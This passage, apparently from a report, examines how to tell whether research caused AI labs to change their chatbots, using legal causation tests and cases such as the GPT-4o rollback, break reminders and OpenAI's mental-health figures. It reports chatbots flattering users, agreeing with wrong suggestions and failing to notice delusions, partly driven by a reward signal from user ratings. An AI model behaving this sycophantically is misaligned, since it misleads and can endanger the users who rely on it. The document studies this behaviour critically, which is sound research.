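Comparisons across labs can fill the role of the unnamed companies in the formula. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the two in their main experiment. Every model offered more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. This imbalance had grown only slightly since 2024, and the increase was not statistically significant. A sharp fall at one lab would therefore stand out, and industry-wide improvement would be a poor explanation for it. However, the test covers only first replies on economic decisions, so it may miss what happens when someone brings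 up a fight with a spouse.

Rankings of labs depend heavily on the test. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scores four models from 0 to 7 on questions about dementia care, at five levels of pressure to agree. At the lowest pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last with 5.2 and Mistral Large came second with 6.0. At the highest, Claude came second with 3.2 and Mistral fell to 0.2. Klem and Peters point to two benchmarks that put Gemini at opposite ends of the sycophancy ranking.

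Results for delusions also depend on the test. Spiral-Bench simulates conversations with an impressionable user. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points on it in 2025, while a DeepSeek model scored 22.4. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in *AI induced psychosis*, a 2025 investigation that used a different set of simulated users. A claim that a lab fixed a problem is much more reliable if the improvement appears on at least two tests designed by different people.

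A better score doesn't always mean less harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, which had 1,500 participants, the standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. On average, people still moved away from that leaning after talking to the chatbot, probably because it also told them useful things they hadn't considered. This result may not apply to personal conflicts, where Cheng and colleagues found harmful effects.

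### Disclosing findings at random times

Measurement can show that a model's behavior changed, by how much, and how specific the change was, but not why it changed. Kirgis and colleagues note that GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o came after intense public criticism and major lawsuits, and take this as a sign that company policy can affect such behavior. That inference is reasonable, but the scores would have been the same whether OpenAI acted on a research paper, the lawsuits, or its own tests.

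Researchers could better identify what caused a change by controlling when each lab learns of their findings. The *Gender Shades* researchers wrote to all three companies on the same day, so anything else that happened that winter could have affected all of them at once. Suppose they had instead written to one company at a time, in random order, and retested all three every month. If each company had improved only after its own letter, a common cause such as press coverage would be a poor explanation, because its effects would be unlikely to follow that random order.

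Changes that follow the order of the letters are stronger evidence when more labs are involved. If the letters made no difference, the chance that *k* labs would change in the same order as the letters is 1/*k*!. That is 1 in 120 for five labs but 1 in 6 for three, so a match among only three labs proves little.

Staggered letters are hard to time. The three companies took between 66 and 190 days to release new versions, so the effects of letters sent a few weeks apart would be hard to distinguish. Letters sent six months apart would take two years to reach five labs, and word would get out before then. Delay is also hard to defend if the finding concerns serious harm, since the last lab's users would stay at risk for the sake of the experiment.

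Randomizing findings within one lab seems more workable. A team with 12 separate, minor findings about a chatbot could report six at random and hold back the other six until after the next major update. Both sets would face the same engineers, lawsuits and news. If the reports made no difference and the lab fixed exactly six problems, the chance of it fixing the six reported ones would be 1 in 924. The main weakness is spillover, because retraining a model to fix one kind of flattery may reduce the others. The two sets would then look alike even if the reports had influenced the lab.

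Even a clear result would apply to the reported problems as a group, not to each fix. If the lab fixed five of the reported problems and two of the unreported ones, the best estimate is that reporting led to about three fixes. The other two would probably have happened anyway, and there is no way to tell from the test scores which two.

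## Whether the change would have happened anyway

Anyone who credits a study with a lab's change is claiming that the lab would have acted differently, or later, without the study. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done, and labs seldom receive findings in the random order that would let researchers estimate it. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether someone's conduct caused an injury, and the tests lawyers developed for it work fairly well for AI labs.

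### The but-for test and the two fires

The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. For a lab, the test is whether it would have made the change without the study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* traces the test's appeal to people's concern with whether an act made a difference to how things turned out.

The but-for test fails when several causes would each have been enough, which lawyers call overdetermination. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, and either could have destroyed it alone. The house would still have burned without one of them, so under the but-for test neither fire caused the damage, but courts reject that conclusion.

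The same thing can happen at a lab. Suppose a study (R) and a wave of user complaints (C) arrive in the same week, and either would lead to a fix as long as engineers (E) are free to make it:

(R and E) or (C and E)

Either the study or the complaints would have been enough to produce the fix, as long as the engineers had free time to make it. Under the but-for test, only the engineers' free time therefore counts as a cause, and neither the study nor the complaints gets any credit.

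The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed a repair, the NESS test, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. The test is closely related to Mackie's INUS condition, which Mayne used for contribution analysis. The study and the engineers were enough together, but the engineers alone were not, so the study was a cause. The complaints were also a cause by the same reasoning. Fumerton and Kress (2001) wrote that no critic had undermined the test's central thrust. Wright has since reported that academics generally accept it, and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it.

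Every condition in the set must have been in place. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, the late fire isn't a cause, because there was no house left to burn. Lawyers call this preemption. Similarly, if a lab approves a fix on Monday because of complaints, a study that arrives on Wednesday didn't cause the fix. But if the lab acted on the study on Monday and the complaints arrived on Wednesday, the study did cause the fix, even though the complaints would have led to the same fix two days later. A critic can therefore be right that the lab would have made the fix anyway without showing that the study played no part.

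A study can contribute to a lab's decision without influencing the lab. If the study and the complaints arrived together and each was enough to prompt the change, the study contributed to the decision, but the lab would have acted without it. The study influenced the lab only if it also affected the timing or content of the change.

Research will often be the weaker of two causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a victim who dies from loss of blood after two attackers each inflict a stab wound, only one of which is fatal. Courts always hold the attacker who inflicted the fatal wound liable, but they are inconsistent about the other. An academic paper that reaches a manager at the same time as a wrongful-death lawsuit is much like the nonfatal wound. In such a case, asking what the paper changed about the fix is probably more useful than arguing about whether it "contributed".

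The NESS test also has a weakness when applied to a company. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, base the idea of a sufficient set on laws of nature, but no such law covers what managers do after reading a paper. The test clarifies what a claim of contribution means, but somebody still has to find evidence that this study, together with the other conditions in this company, was enough to produce the change.

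### At all, as soon, and in the same way

Some defenders of the but-for test try to save it by describing the result in more detail. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, takes this approach. The test is then whether, without one of the fires, the house would still have burned down when, where and how it did. This makes each of the two fires more likely to pass.

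Wright and Puppe object that anything becomes a cause if the outcome is described in enough detail. If the injured person was wearing a hat, the hat was necessary for "an injury to a person in a hat". Similarly, any paper that a lab's announcement cites was necessary for "the change as announced". Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the details before looking at the case and including only those that matter. For a lab's change, it seems worth asking whether the lab would have acted at all, as soon, and in the same way without the study.

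The answers can be far apart. Suppose that without the study, a lab would have fixed a problem at a random time, after an average wait of six months. The chance that it would have acted within a year is then:

1 − exp(−12/6) ≈ 86%

If the study leads the lab to act today, users get the fix six months earlier on average, although they would very likely have got it within a year anyway. Six months matters a great deal for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. In this example, researchers who say the lab would never have acted without them are probably wrong, but a lab that dismisses the study because the fix was coming anyway is ignoring the six-month delay that the study prevented.

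### Rival explanations and their traces

To judge what a lab would have done without a study, an analyst needs to know what else was pushing it to change. Seven alternative causes come up repeatedly, and each would tend to leave different evidence.

| Rival explanation | Traces to look for |
|---|---|
| User complaints | A burst of posts or support tickets before the decision; a response within days; a fix that covers what users complained about and little else |
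| Press coverage | Reporters' questions to the lab before publication; a change close to the publication date; a fix for the incidents in the story |
| Lawsuits | A dated court filing; features for the kind of user in the case, such as teenagers |
| Regulators | A letter, an inquiry or a law with a deadline; wording that follows legal definitions; several companies acting by the same date |
| Competitors | An earlier product with the same feature, perhaps with the same settings |
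| Commercial motives | Internal usage or cost targets; test results showing that the change helps to meet them; a quick reversal if usage falls |
| Work already under way | Drafts, data or code older than the study; a finished fix sooner than anyone could have built it from scratch |

Outsiders can learn more from finding no lawsuit than from finding no complaints, because a lawsuit leaves a dated public filing. They can't see complaints to a support desk or a lawyer's private letter.

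Several other pressures could often explain the same change. Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. By then, Fortune (2025) reported, it faced several lawsuits over young users, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide. The BBC had found chatbots on the site impersonating two dead British teenagers, and Government Technology reported that politicians were passing new laws on chatbot safety. The company explained its decision by "the questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology, which could refer to any of these pressures or to academic research. A researcher who wanted credit for the decision would have to find a feature of it that the lawsuits, the press and the politicians don't explain.

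Some apparent rival explanations for a lab's change are part of the path from the study to the lab. If reporters wrote about a chatbot because they had read the study, their articles would not have appeared without it. Press coverage is a rival explanation only to the extent that it would have appeared without the study. Similarly, a competitor's feature is part of the path if the competitor got the idea from the study.

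### Labs that saw the same study

Comparing labs that have seen the same study but come under different pressure offers a partial check on whether a change would have happened anyway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and put their test online. All five were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user challenged it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

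From October 2023, any of the three companies could have run this test before each release. Eighteen months later, OpenAI still had no specific check for sycophancy before deployment. The study alone was therefore not enough to make OpenAI adopt one. GPT-4's relatively good result may even have made the problem look less urgent to OpenAI.

Anthropic is a poor comparison because most of the paper's authors worked there and the company had its own test by 2022. Meta would be a better comparison. If Meta also did nothing until users complained, that would strengthen the case that complaints mattered more than the paper.

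Even a perfect match of this kind shows only whether a study was *sufficient* to cause the change. To find out whether it was *necessary*, we would need a lab that faced the same pressure but hadn't seen the study, and there are few such labs because the papers are public. The closest substitute is a company that made a similar change before the study came out.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 is unusually well documented. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's postmortem gives a day-by-day account.

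Engineers had built many candidate updates. The one staff called HH did best in A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and compare their behavior with that of other users. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI launched it even though staff who tried it beforehand thought it seemed off. OpenAI and the *Times* differ on how clearly those staff identified the problem.

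OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28 it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

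OpenAI would almost certainly have withdrawn the update without any research on sycophancy. People could notice the flattery without reading a paper, and three days left little time for research to influence the company's decision. In its first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up".

The version OpenAI restored is another clue. It was a late-March update called GG, which was also too flattering according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in math, science and coding. A company that was mainly following the research on sycophancy would have had good reason to go back further, but OpenAI removed only the version that had set off the outcry.

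Research could have helped with the diagnosis. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues had already analyzed 15,000 pairs of chatbot responses and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Staff who knew that result might have suspected the ratings immediately. But they could also have found the cause by checking the components of the update, which is how Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the search.

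The published findings would not have made it obvious, either, that one more reward signal would push this particular model too far. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has since narrowed those findings. Across three datasets, the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

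The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added to its release process are a separate change, and there is a stronger case for attributing them to research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests was already under way and that OpenAI decided after the incident to speed it up, so the complaints can't have started the work. Without the complaints, OpenAI would probably still have finished some kind of test, but later.

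Researchers came up with the idea of testing for sycophancy as a distinct fault and published ways of doing it. One had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, a year before Anthropic developed its test. People at OpenAI knew this literature. In a paper that appeared the same month as the failed update, Phang and colleagues, four of them from OpenAI, listed sycophancy among the ways a model might exploit social cues to win higher ratings, and cited outside work from 2024 on the subject.

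Research plausibly supplied content for OpenAI's tests, and the outcry prompted OpenAI to add them when it did. Sharma and colleagues challenged each model's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If OpenAI's tests used the same challenge on the same questions, the case for influence would be much stronger, but the postmortem doesn't describe the tests in that much detail and cites no outside study.

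It is harder to credit any single paper, because more than one could have given OpenAI's engineers the idea. Without Sharma and colleagues' study, the engineers could have taken it from Anthropic's earlier test, and without that test, they could have taken it from the study. Each paper would therefore fail the but-for test, even if OpenAI would have been much slower to build its own test if none of them had been published.

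Wright and Puppe warn that treating the whole literature as one cause lets in irrelevant factors, because a group that includes the real cause remains necessary even if someone adds a member that did nothing. Under the NESS test, only the papers that OpenAI's staff drew on would count, and no outsider knows which those were. On the four-step scale, the claim that sycophancy research influenced the tests is plausible, but the claim that Sharma and colleagues' paper in particular influenced them is at most coincident.

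### Break reminders

On August 4, 2025, ChatGPT began showing users a message during long sessions that asked whether it was a good time for a break. OpenAI's announcement, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), doesn't name a study, but it mentions the withdrawn update and cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Going only by its citations, a reader would conclude that research played no part in the feature.

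In their *Times* investigation, by contrast, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers said the idea of nudging people to take breaks came out of the company's joint study with the MIT Media Lab. The study's findings about heavy users went online in March 2025. But the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and badly designed. The suggestion lapsed and was revived only months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered.

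Skeptics had a point about the design of the 981-person trial. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but not to different amounts of use. People who used ChatGPT most ended up socializing less and depending on it more, but this could be partly because lonelier people used it more. Participants who socialized less at the start spent slightly more time with the chatbot. The trial was also short, relied on self-reports, and had no comparison group that didn't use chatbots. It gave OpenAI a reason to worry about very long sessions but didn't show that shorter ones would help.

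Comparing the feature with the published papers would also not have revealed the connection. Phang and colleagues mainly call for better ways to measure emotional effects. The companion paper on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), comes closer to the feature by recommending moderate use. It also suggests that as a person spends more time with a chatbot, it could become more emotionally distant and encourage them to connect with other people. Neither paper's discussion proposes a break reminder. If the safety researchers are right, the idea reached the product through conversations among colleagues.

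OpenAI could easily have found the idea for the reminder elsewhere. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) compared it to those on streaming services and social networks. In December 2024, Character.AI, a direct competitor, announced a notice about time spent chatting, according to the Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024). TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that all users would see the notice after an hour of chatting.

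Character.AI is the kind of comparison that Sharma and colleagues' study lacked. Under pressure from lawsuits, the company acted about three months before the OpenAI–MIT findings were public. Its notice shows that a chatbot company could decide on a break reminder without those findings, but not that OpenAI would have, since Character.AI's users come for companionship and its lawsuits involved children.

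OpenAI's addition of reminders looks like a case of preemption. The study may have given the company the idea first, though the competitor's example could have supplied it otherwise. If so, the study was a cause even though OpenAI might well have added reminders without it. Whether this is right depends on whether the product team revived the researchers' suggestion in the summer or copied the feature from another service. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account favors a revival, but the people who trace the idea to the study are safety researchers at OpenAI, whose colleagues ran it. They had some reason to credit the study, though they also made the unflattering admission that they had hesitated to push for the feature.

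The reports of severe effects are the most likely trigger. OpenAI had had the study for months without launching the feature, so the study wasn't sufficient alone. The dates don't clearly separate the two causes, because Altman began receiving strange emails from users in March, the same month as the findings. Staff accounts help more, since Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails had put the new behavior "on our radar". A well-known lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, couldn't have triggered the launch because they sued after it, later in August.

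A commercial motive is harder to exclude, even though a reminder to stop chatting might seem to cost OpenAI money. The company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people came back, so a reminder that shortened sessions without putting users off would fit that goal.

Reports of harm alone could have led to many other fixes. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was developing tools to detect distress and would stop ChatGPT from giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a partner. The study is a good explanation for why the changes included a limit on long sessions, because its main finding was about heavy use. Its influence on the content is plausible, and the evidence is stronger than for the sycophancy tests because people inside the company connect this feature to this study. The claim would become contributory if a message or meeting record showed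 the product team taking up the researchers' suggestion. Even then, OpenAI would have been responding to research it had helped to run.

### Counterfactuals about a single company

One objection to all of this is that nobody can test a claim about what one company would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a court case about a sailor who went overboard from a tug with no life preserver and drowned. To decide whether one would have saved him, the court had to guess whether anyone would have thought to throw it, thrown it in time and got it close enough. Wright and Puppe add that the imagined alternative is often vague. Supposing that a driver had not been going ten miles an hour over the limit, for example, leaves open how fast the driver would have been going instead, or whether the driver would have been playing golf.

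"Without the study" could mean that the researchers never ran it, that they published it six months later, or that another team published the same result. Whether the lab would still have made the change can depend on which meaning we use. If three groups were about to report the same problem, losing one paper might have delayed the change by only a few weeks.

The objection holds for many counterfactual claims, but some are much better constrained than others. When we ask whether OpenAI would have withdrawn the April update without Sharma and colleagues' paper, we can keep everything else about that weekend the same. The flattery was obvious, users were angry, and OpenAI had the previous version ready, so it is hard to see why the company would have kept the update. Asking what OpenAI would have done if nobody had studied sycophancy since 2021 means imagining how four years of AI research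 would have gone differently, and any answer is close to guesswork.

The break reminders are somewhere in between. OpenAI did not act for months when it had the study but not the later reports, and Character.AI, a similar company, already had its notice before the findings came out. Neither case is a controlled experiment, but together they rule out the strongest claims on both sides: that the study was enough to make OpenAI act, and that only this study could have led a company to the idea.

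Wright and Puppe would rather avoid counterfactuals altogether. They quote the legal scholar Leon Green's complaint that asking what would have happened takes "the eye off the ball", when the real question is how things did happen. This is sound advice about where to start, because a documented path from a study to a decision is better evidence than speculation about a world without the study. But someone deciding which research to fund still has to consider the counterfactual, because they need to know what difference the research made.

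Some courts accept a weaker claim when no one can prove what would have happened without an act. They ask whether the harm would have been less likely without it. An analyst can similarly ask how much a study raised the chance of a change. One person might think there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would have added break reminders by the end of 2025 without the MIT study, and another might say 80%. Their disagreement is largely about how obvious the feature was, and they could partly resolve it by counting how many other chatbot companies added break reminders without a study of their own.

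## Why a lab's own account is hard to verify

A lab's self-report, its published account of a change, usually makes three claims: that the lab changed something, that the change worked, and that research or expert advice was the reason for it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, but readers tend to accept or reject all three together.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Some developers cite high GPQA scores as proof of scientific reasoning, but the scores mostly show that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in three sciences. A lab also goes beyond its evidence when it offers a better test score as proof that it listened to researchers.

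| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| "We changed this" | Training data, code or prompts from before and after | Whether the model behaves differently, but not what the lab did to it |
| "It worked" | The same sound test on both versions, and fewer harmful answers in real use | The results of their own tests, but not the lab's tests or its users' conversations |
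| "This research is why" | Decision records from the time, and reasons to think the lab would otherwise have acted differently | Whether the research came early enough and resembles the change |

A lab's claim about why it made a change is the hardest part of its account to check because it depends on what people at the lab knew and thought before they decided.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

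OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) describes a GPT-5 Instant update that users had received on October 3. According to the post, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65–80%.

That range comes from OpenAI's estimates for real use. The post also gives results from an automated test and from clinicians who rated answers. On the automated test, compliance with OpenAI's desired behavior in mental health conversations rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Converting the other scores the same way makes the three kinds of evidence easier to compare.

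| Reduction in undesired answers | Older model | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate from real use | August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Automated test | August GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% (677 answers) | 52% (630 answers) | 42% (507 answers) |

The clinicians found much smaller improvements than the automated test did, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August GPT-5. If both methods had measured the same thing, the new model would give 11% as many bad answers on mental health as the August GPT-5 and 61% as many as GPT-4o. The August model would then give more than five times as many bad answers as GPT-4o. That is hard to believe, so much of the gap probably comes from the tests and not from the models. Self-harm also showed the smallest improvement on the automated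 test but the largest in the clinicians' ratings.

The clinicians' result is unlikely to be chance. If each model wrote half of the 677 mental health answers, and the clinicians faulted half of GPT-4o's, a 39% reduction would lower the share of faulted answers by 19.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The post's figures could all be accurate, and the model probably did improve. But the headline figure of 65–80% is more impressive than the 39–52% improvement over GPT-4o that the clinicians found.

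The estimates from real use are the most relevant to users and the hardest to check. OpenAI gives the reduction but not the starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of such conversations to 3.5%, or from 60% to 21%. The conversations are also very rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary messages would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers.

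Outsiders also can't tell how much of the 65% reduction for self-harm came from retraining. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the new model and "additional safeguards" together, and by then it was also sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

### Who decides what a good answer is

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe ideal and undesired answers in sensitive conversations. It uses them both to teach the model and to track its performance. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guide, but someone outside OpenAI would have to judge whether the guide is right.

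One of the post's examples shows how people can disagree about this. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that they deserve connection with others too, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. OpenAI presented the reply as an example of good behavior, but the technology newsletter Platformer objected that it invites the user to compliment the chatbot, which is an odd way to reduce someone's dependence on it.

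OpenAI also describes the standard in two ways. In the post, OpenAI reports that 92% of answers were "compliant with our desired behaviors". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published the same day, reports what is evidently the same score as 0.926 but defines it as the share of answers that OpenAI's policies don't forbid. These standards differ because a bland reply that ignores a person's distress might break no rule and still be far from what a psychiatrist would want.

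Psychiatrists don't always agree with one another, either. The clinicians reached the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. If clinicians approved of half the answers, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate. If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't report what share of answers the clinicians approved of.

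The improvement could still be real despite this disagreement. The true reduction could even be larger than 39%, because random rating errors usually make two models look more alike. But the ratings would be misleading if clinicians knew which model had written each answer and expected the new one to be better. The post doesn't say whether OpenAI hid the models' identities from them.

### Choosing the test and the baseline

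The starting score of 27% was low partly because of how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI explains in the addendum that it based the test on cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It then ran the August model on the finished test, which is better than relying on the bad answers that led it to choose those cases. But a test built from an old model's weaknesses is good at showing that a new model has fixed them and poor at finding new weaknesses.

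The mental health and emotional reliance tests were both new, and scores on them rose by 65 and 47 percentage points. The other 11 scores for disallowed content rose by about 5 points on average, although the extremism score fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had concentrated on mental health and largely succeeded, but also if the new tests gave the August model an unusually low starting point, and one can't distinguish between these explanations from the published scores.

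What a reader learns also depends on which document they read. For self-harm, the scores in the post imply a 61% reduction in undesired answers. The addendum compares the same two models on two other self-harm tests, where the scores imply reductions of 47% and 44%. It also reports that the new model's rate of factual errors on a set of short questions rose from 49% to 52%, which the post leaves out.

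OpenAI warned in October 2025 that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, and they soon stopped being comparable. By March 2026, when it published the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, the company had introduced mental health tests in which a simulated user responds to the model. The older tests graded only the final reply in a fixed conversation, while the new ones grade every reply and report the share that comply. A model that gave one dangerous reply in every 20-reply conversation would score 95%. The results don't include the October 2025 model, so they can't show whether its improvement lasted.

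A model's score can change even when the names of the model and the test stay the same. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on the new self-harm test in March and 0.816 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card published in August. Its share of unsafe replies had roughly doubled, from 8.9% to 18.4%. OpenAI notes that it runs comparisons on the latest versions of older models and that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so outsiders can't tell whether the model got worse or the test got harder.

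The August card also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that gave unsafe replies 9.9% of the time on the self-harm test. Whether that is an improvement depends on the baseline used for comparison.

| Baseline | Its unsafe replies | How GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.9% looks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, as reported in March | 8.9% | Slightly worse |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, as reported in August | 18.4% | 46% lower |
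| GPT-5.5 Instant after its June update | 3.3% | Three times as high |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June model it was replacing and reported a statistically significant regression, though it could have led with the more favorable 46%. It also said it had seen no increase in undesired responses when it tried the new model on real users. That may well be true, but only OpenAI has the data needed to check it.

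### IBM's error rate

An earlier case shows that a lab's figure and an outsider's can differ widely without either being false. When IBM announced its new face analysis model in 2018, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini's retest that August found 16.97%, nearly five times as high. The original audit had found 34.7%, so IBM had removed 90% of the errors by its own figure and about half by the outside one.

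The two figures differ largely because IBM and Raji and Buolamwini counted different answers. The software gives each answer a confidence score, and IBM included only answers above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label, male or female, had the higher score. If both figures had come from the same photographs, and the software had done no worse than a coin toss on the faces IBM left out, IBM would have excluded at least 29% of the darker-skinned women. This is only a rough estimate, because IBM used its own replica of the benchmark.

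IBM's method would be reasonable for a customer who discards every uncertain answer, but the outside figure is much closer to the truth for one who uses whatever the software returns. Customers can't tell from a headline figure of 3.46% which case it describes.

Raji and Buolamwini could find the explanation because they had their own benchmark, access to the same commercial product and enough detail about IBM's method. Outsiders can test OpenAI's updated model on their own conversations, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT Media Lab later did so. But outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's tests or examine the real conversations behind the 65–80% figure.

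### What the clinicians' work shows about influence

The October post comes closest to claiming that research influenced OpenAI in its description of the 170 clinicians. They came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists that OpenAI had built, and each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analyzing the model's responses, rating the safety of different models, and giving general guidance.

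These jobs provide very different evidence of influence. A psychiatrist who wrote ideal responses could have shaped the update directly if OpenAI trained on them. One who rated finished models could show whether the update worked, but could have influenced it only if OpenAI made further changes based on the ratings. The post doesn't include the number of clinicians who did each job, so 150 of the 170 could have written responses, or only 10.

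The clinicians probably had more influence on the content of OpenAI's update than on the decision to make one. In the five-step process OpenAI describes, staff define the problem and begin to measure it before outside experts review their definitions. The clinicians "validated" the areas of focus, which implies that OpenAI had already picked them. On the four-step scale, the claim that they shaped the update's content is plausible. To call it contributory, outsiders would need to see, for example, which of the clinicians' responses OpenAI trained on and what it would have used otherwise.

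Clinical advice is also different from sociotechnical research. A psychiatrist's judgment that an answer is unsafe draws on training and experience with patients, but it isn't a study of how chatbots affect their users. The post names no outside study, so a researcher who had published on chatbots and delusions that summer couldn't use the post to show that their work influenced the lab.

The post calls the clinicians who graded answers "independent". They were probably free to give their honest opinions, but OpenAI recruited them, chose the conversations and reported the results. The post doesn't say whether the clinicians who rated the new model's answers had also written ideal responses for it. If they had, they would have been judging how closely the model followed their own advice.

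### Reasons to credit research and reasons not to

Labs have good reasons to say that research guided them. Saying so makes a company look careful, may reassure regulators, and has almost no downside when the research is already popular. Labs also have reasons not to mention research that influenced them, especially when it documented serious harm.

A lab that names a study can help a plaintiff show what the lab knew, which can cost the lab money in a lawsuit. In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleges that the company pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

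Doing research can carry the same risk. AppleInsider's *Mark Zuckerberg continues to blame Apple for Meta's problems* describes a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general contrasted Meta's claims that its platforms were safe for teenagers with internal research that found otherwise. In an email that came out in the lawsuit, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". A company could easily conclude it is safer not to study harm, or not to write down which study changed its mind.

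Because of these incentives, a lab's credit for a study as popular as *Gender Shades* is only weak evidence that the study influenced it. Credit that hurts the lab is much stronger evidence, though it will also be much rarer. For illustration, suppose that crediting a study would help people who are suing the lab, so the lab would do it 20% of the time if the study had influenced it and 2% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the credit raises a 20% probability of influence to 71%.

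Lawyers and press officers can also word a statement so that it supports either conclusion. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, denied that the new model was specifically a response to Buolamwini's paper, but also told MIT News that she was "bringing up some very important points" and that IBM should see how its work stood up to them. Readers can quote the first remark to dismiss the audit's influence or the second to credit it, but neither shows what IBM would have done without the audit.

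Staff may also be honestly mistaken about why their company acted. An engineer who joined a project in August may believe it began in August. People are more likely to remember a paper that caused an argument than the hundreds of support tickets that arrived in the same month. Once the company has published an explanation, staff may start to repeat it as their own memory. A large company may have nobody who saw the whole decision.

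ChatGPT's break reminders show how people can give different accounts of a change without anyone lying. The October post gives no origin for the idea, but OpenAI's safety researchers traced it to the study with the MIT Media Lab. A product manager who revived the idea after reading about users in crisis could sincerely give those crises as the reason.

### Whether a company's word is enough

On October 14, 2025, two weeks before the post on sensitive conversations, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in 2024, responded in the *New York Times* that month. He argued that people deserve "more than just a company's word" and called on OpenAI to prove its claim, as quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s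 Failed Its Users*.

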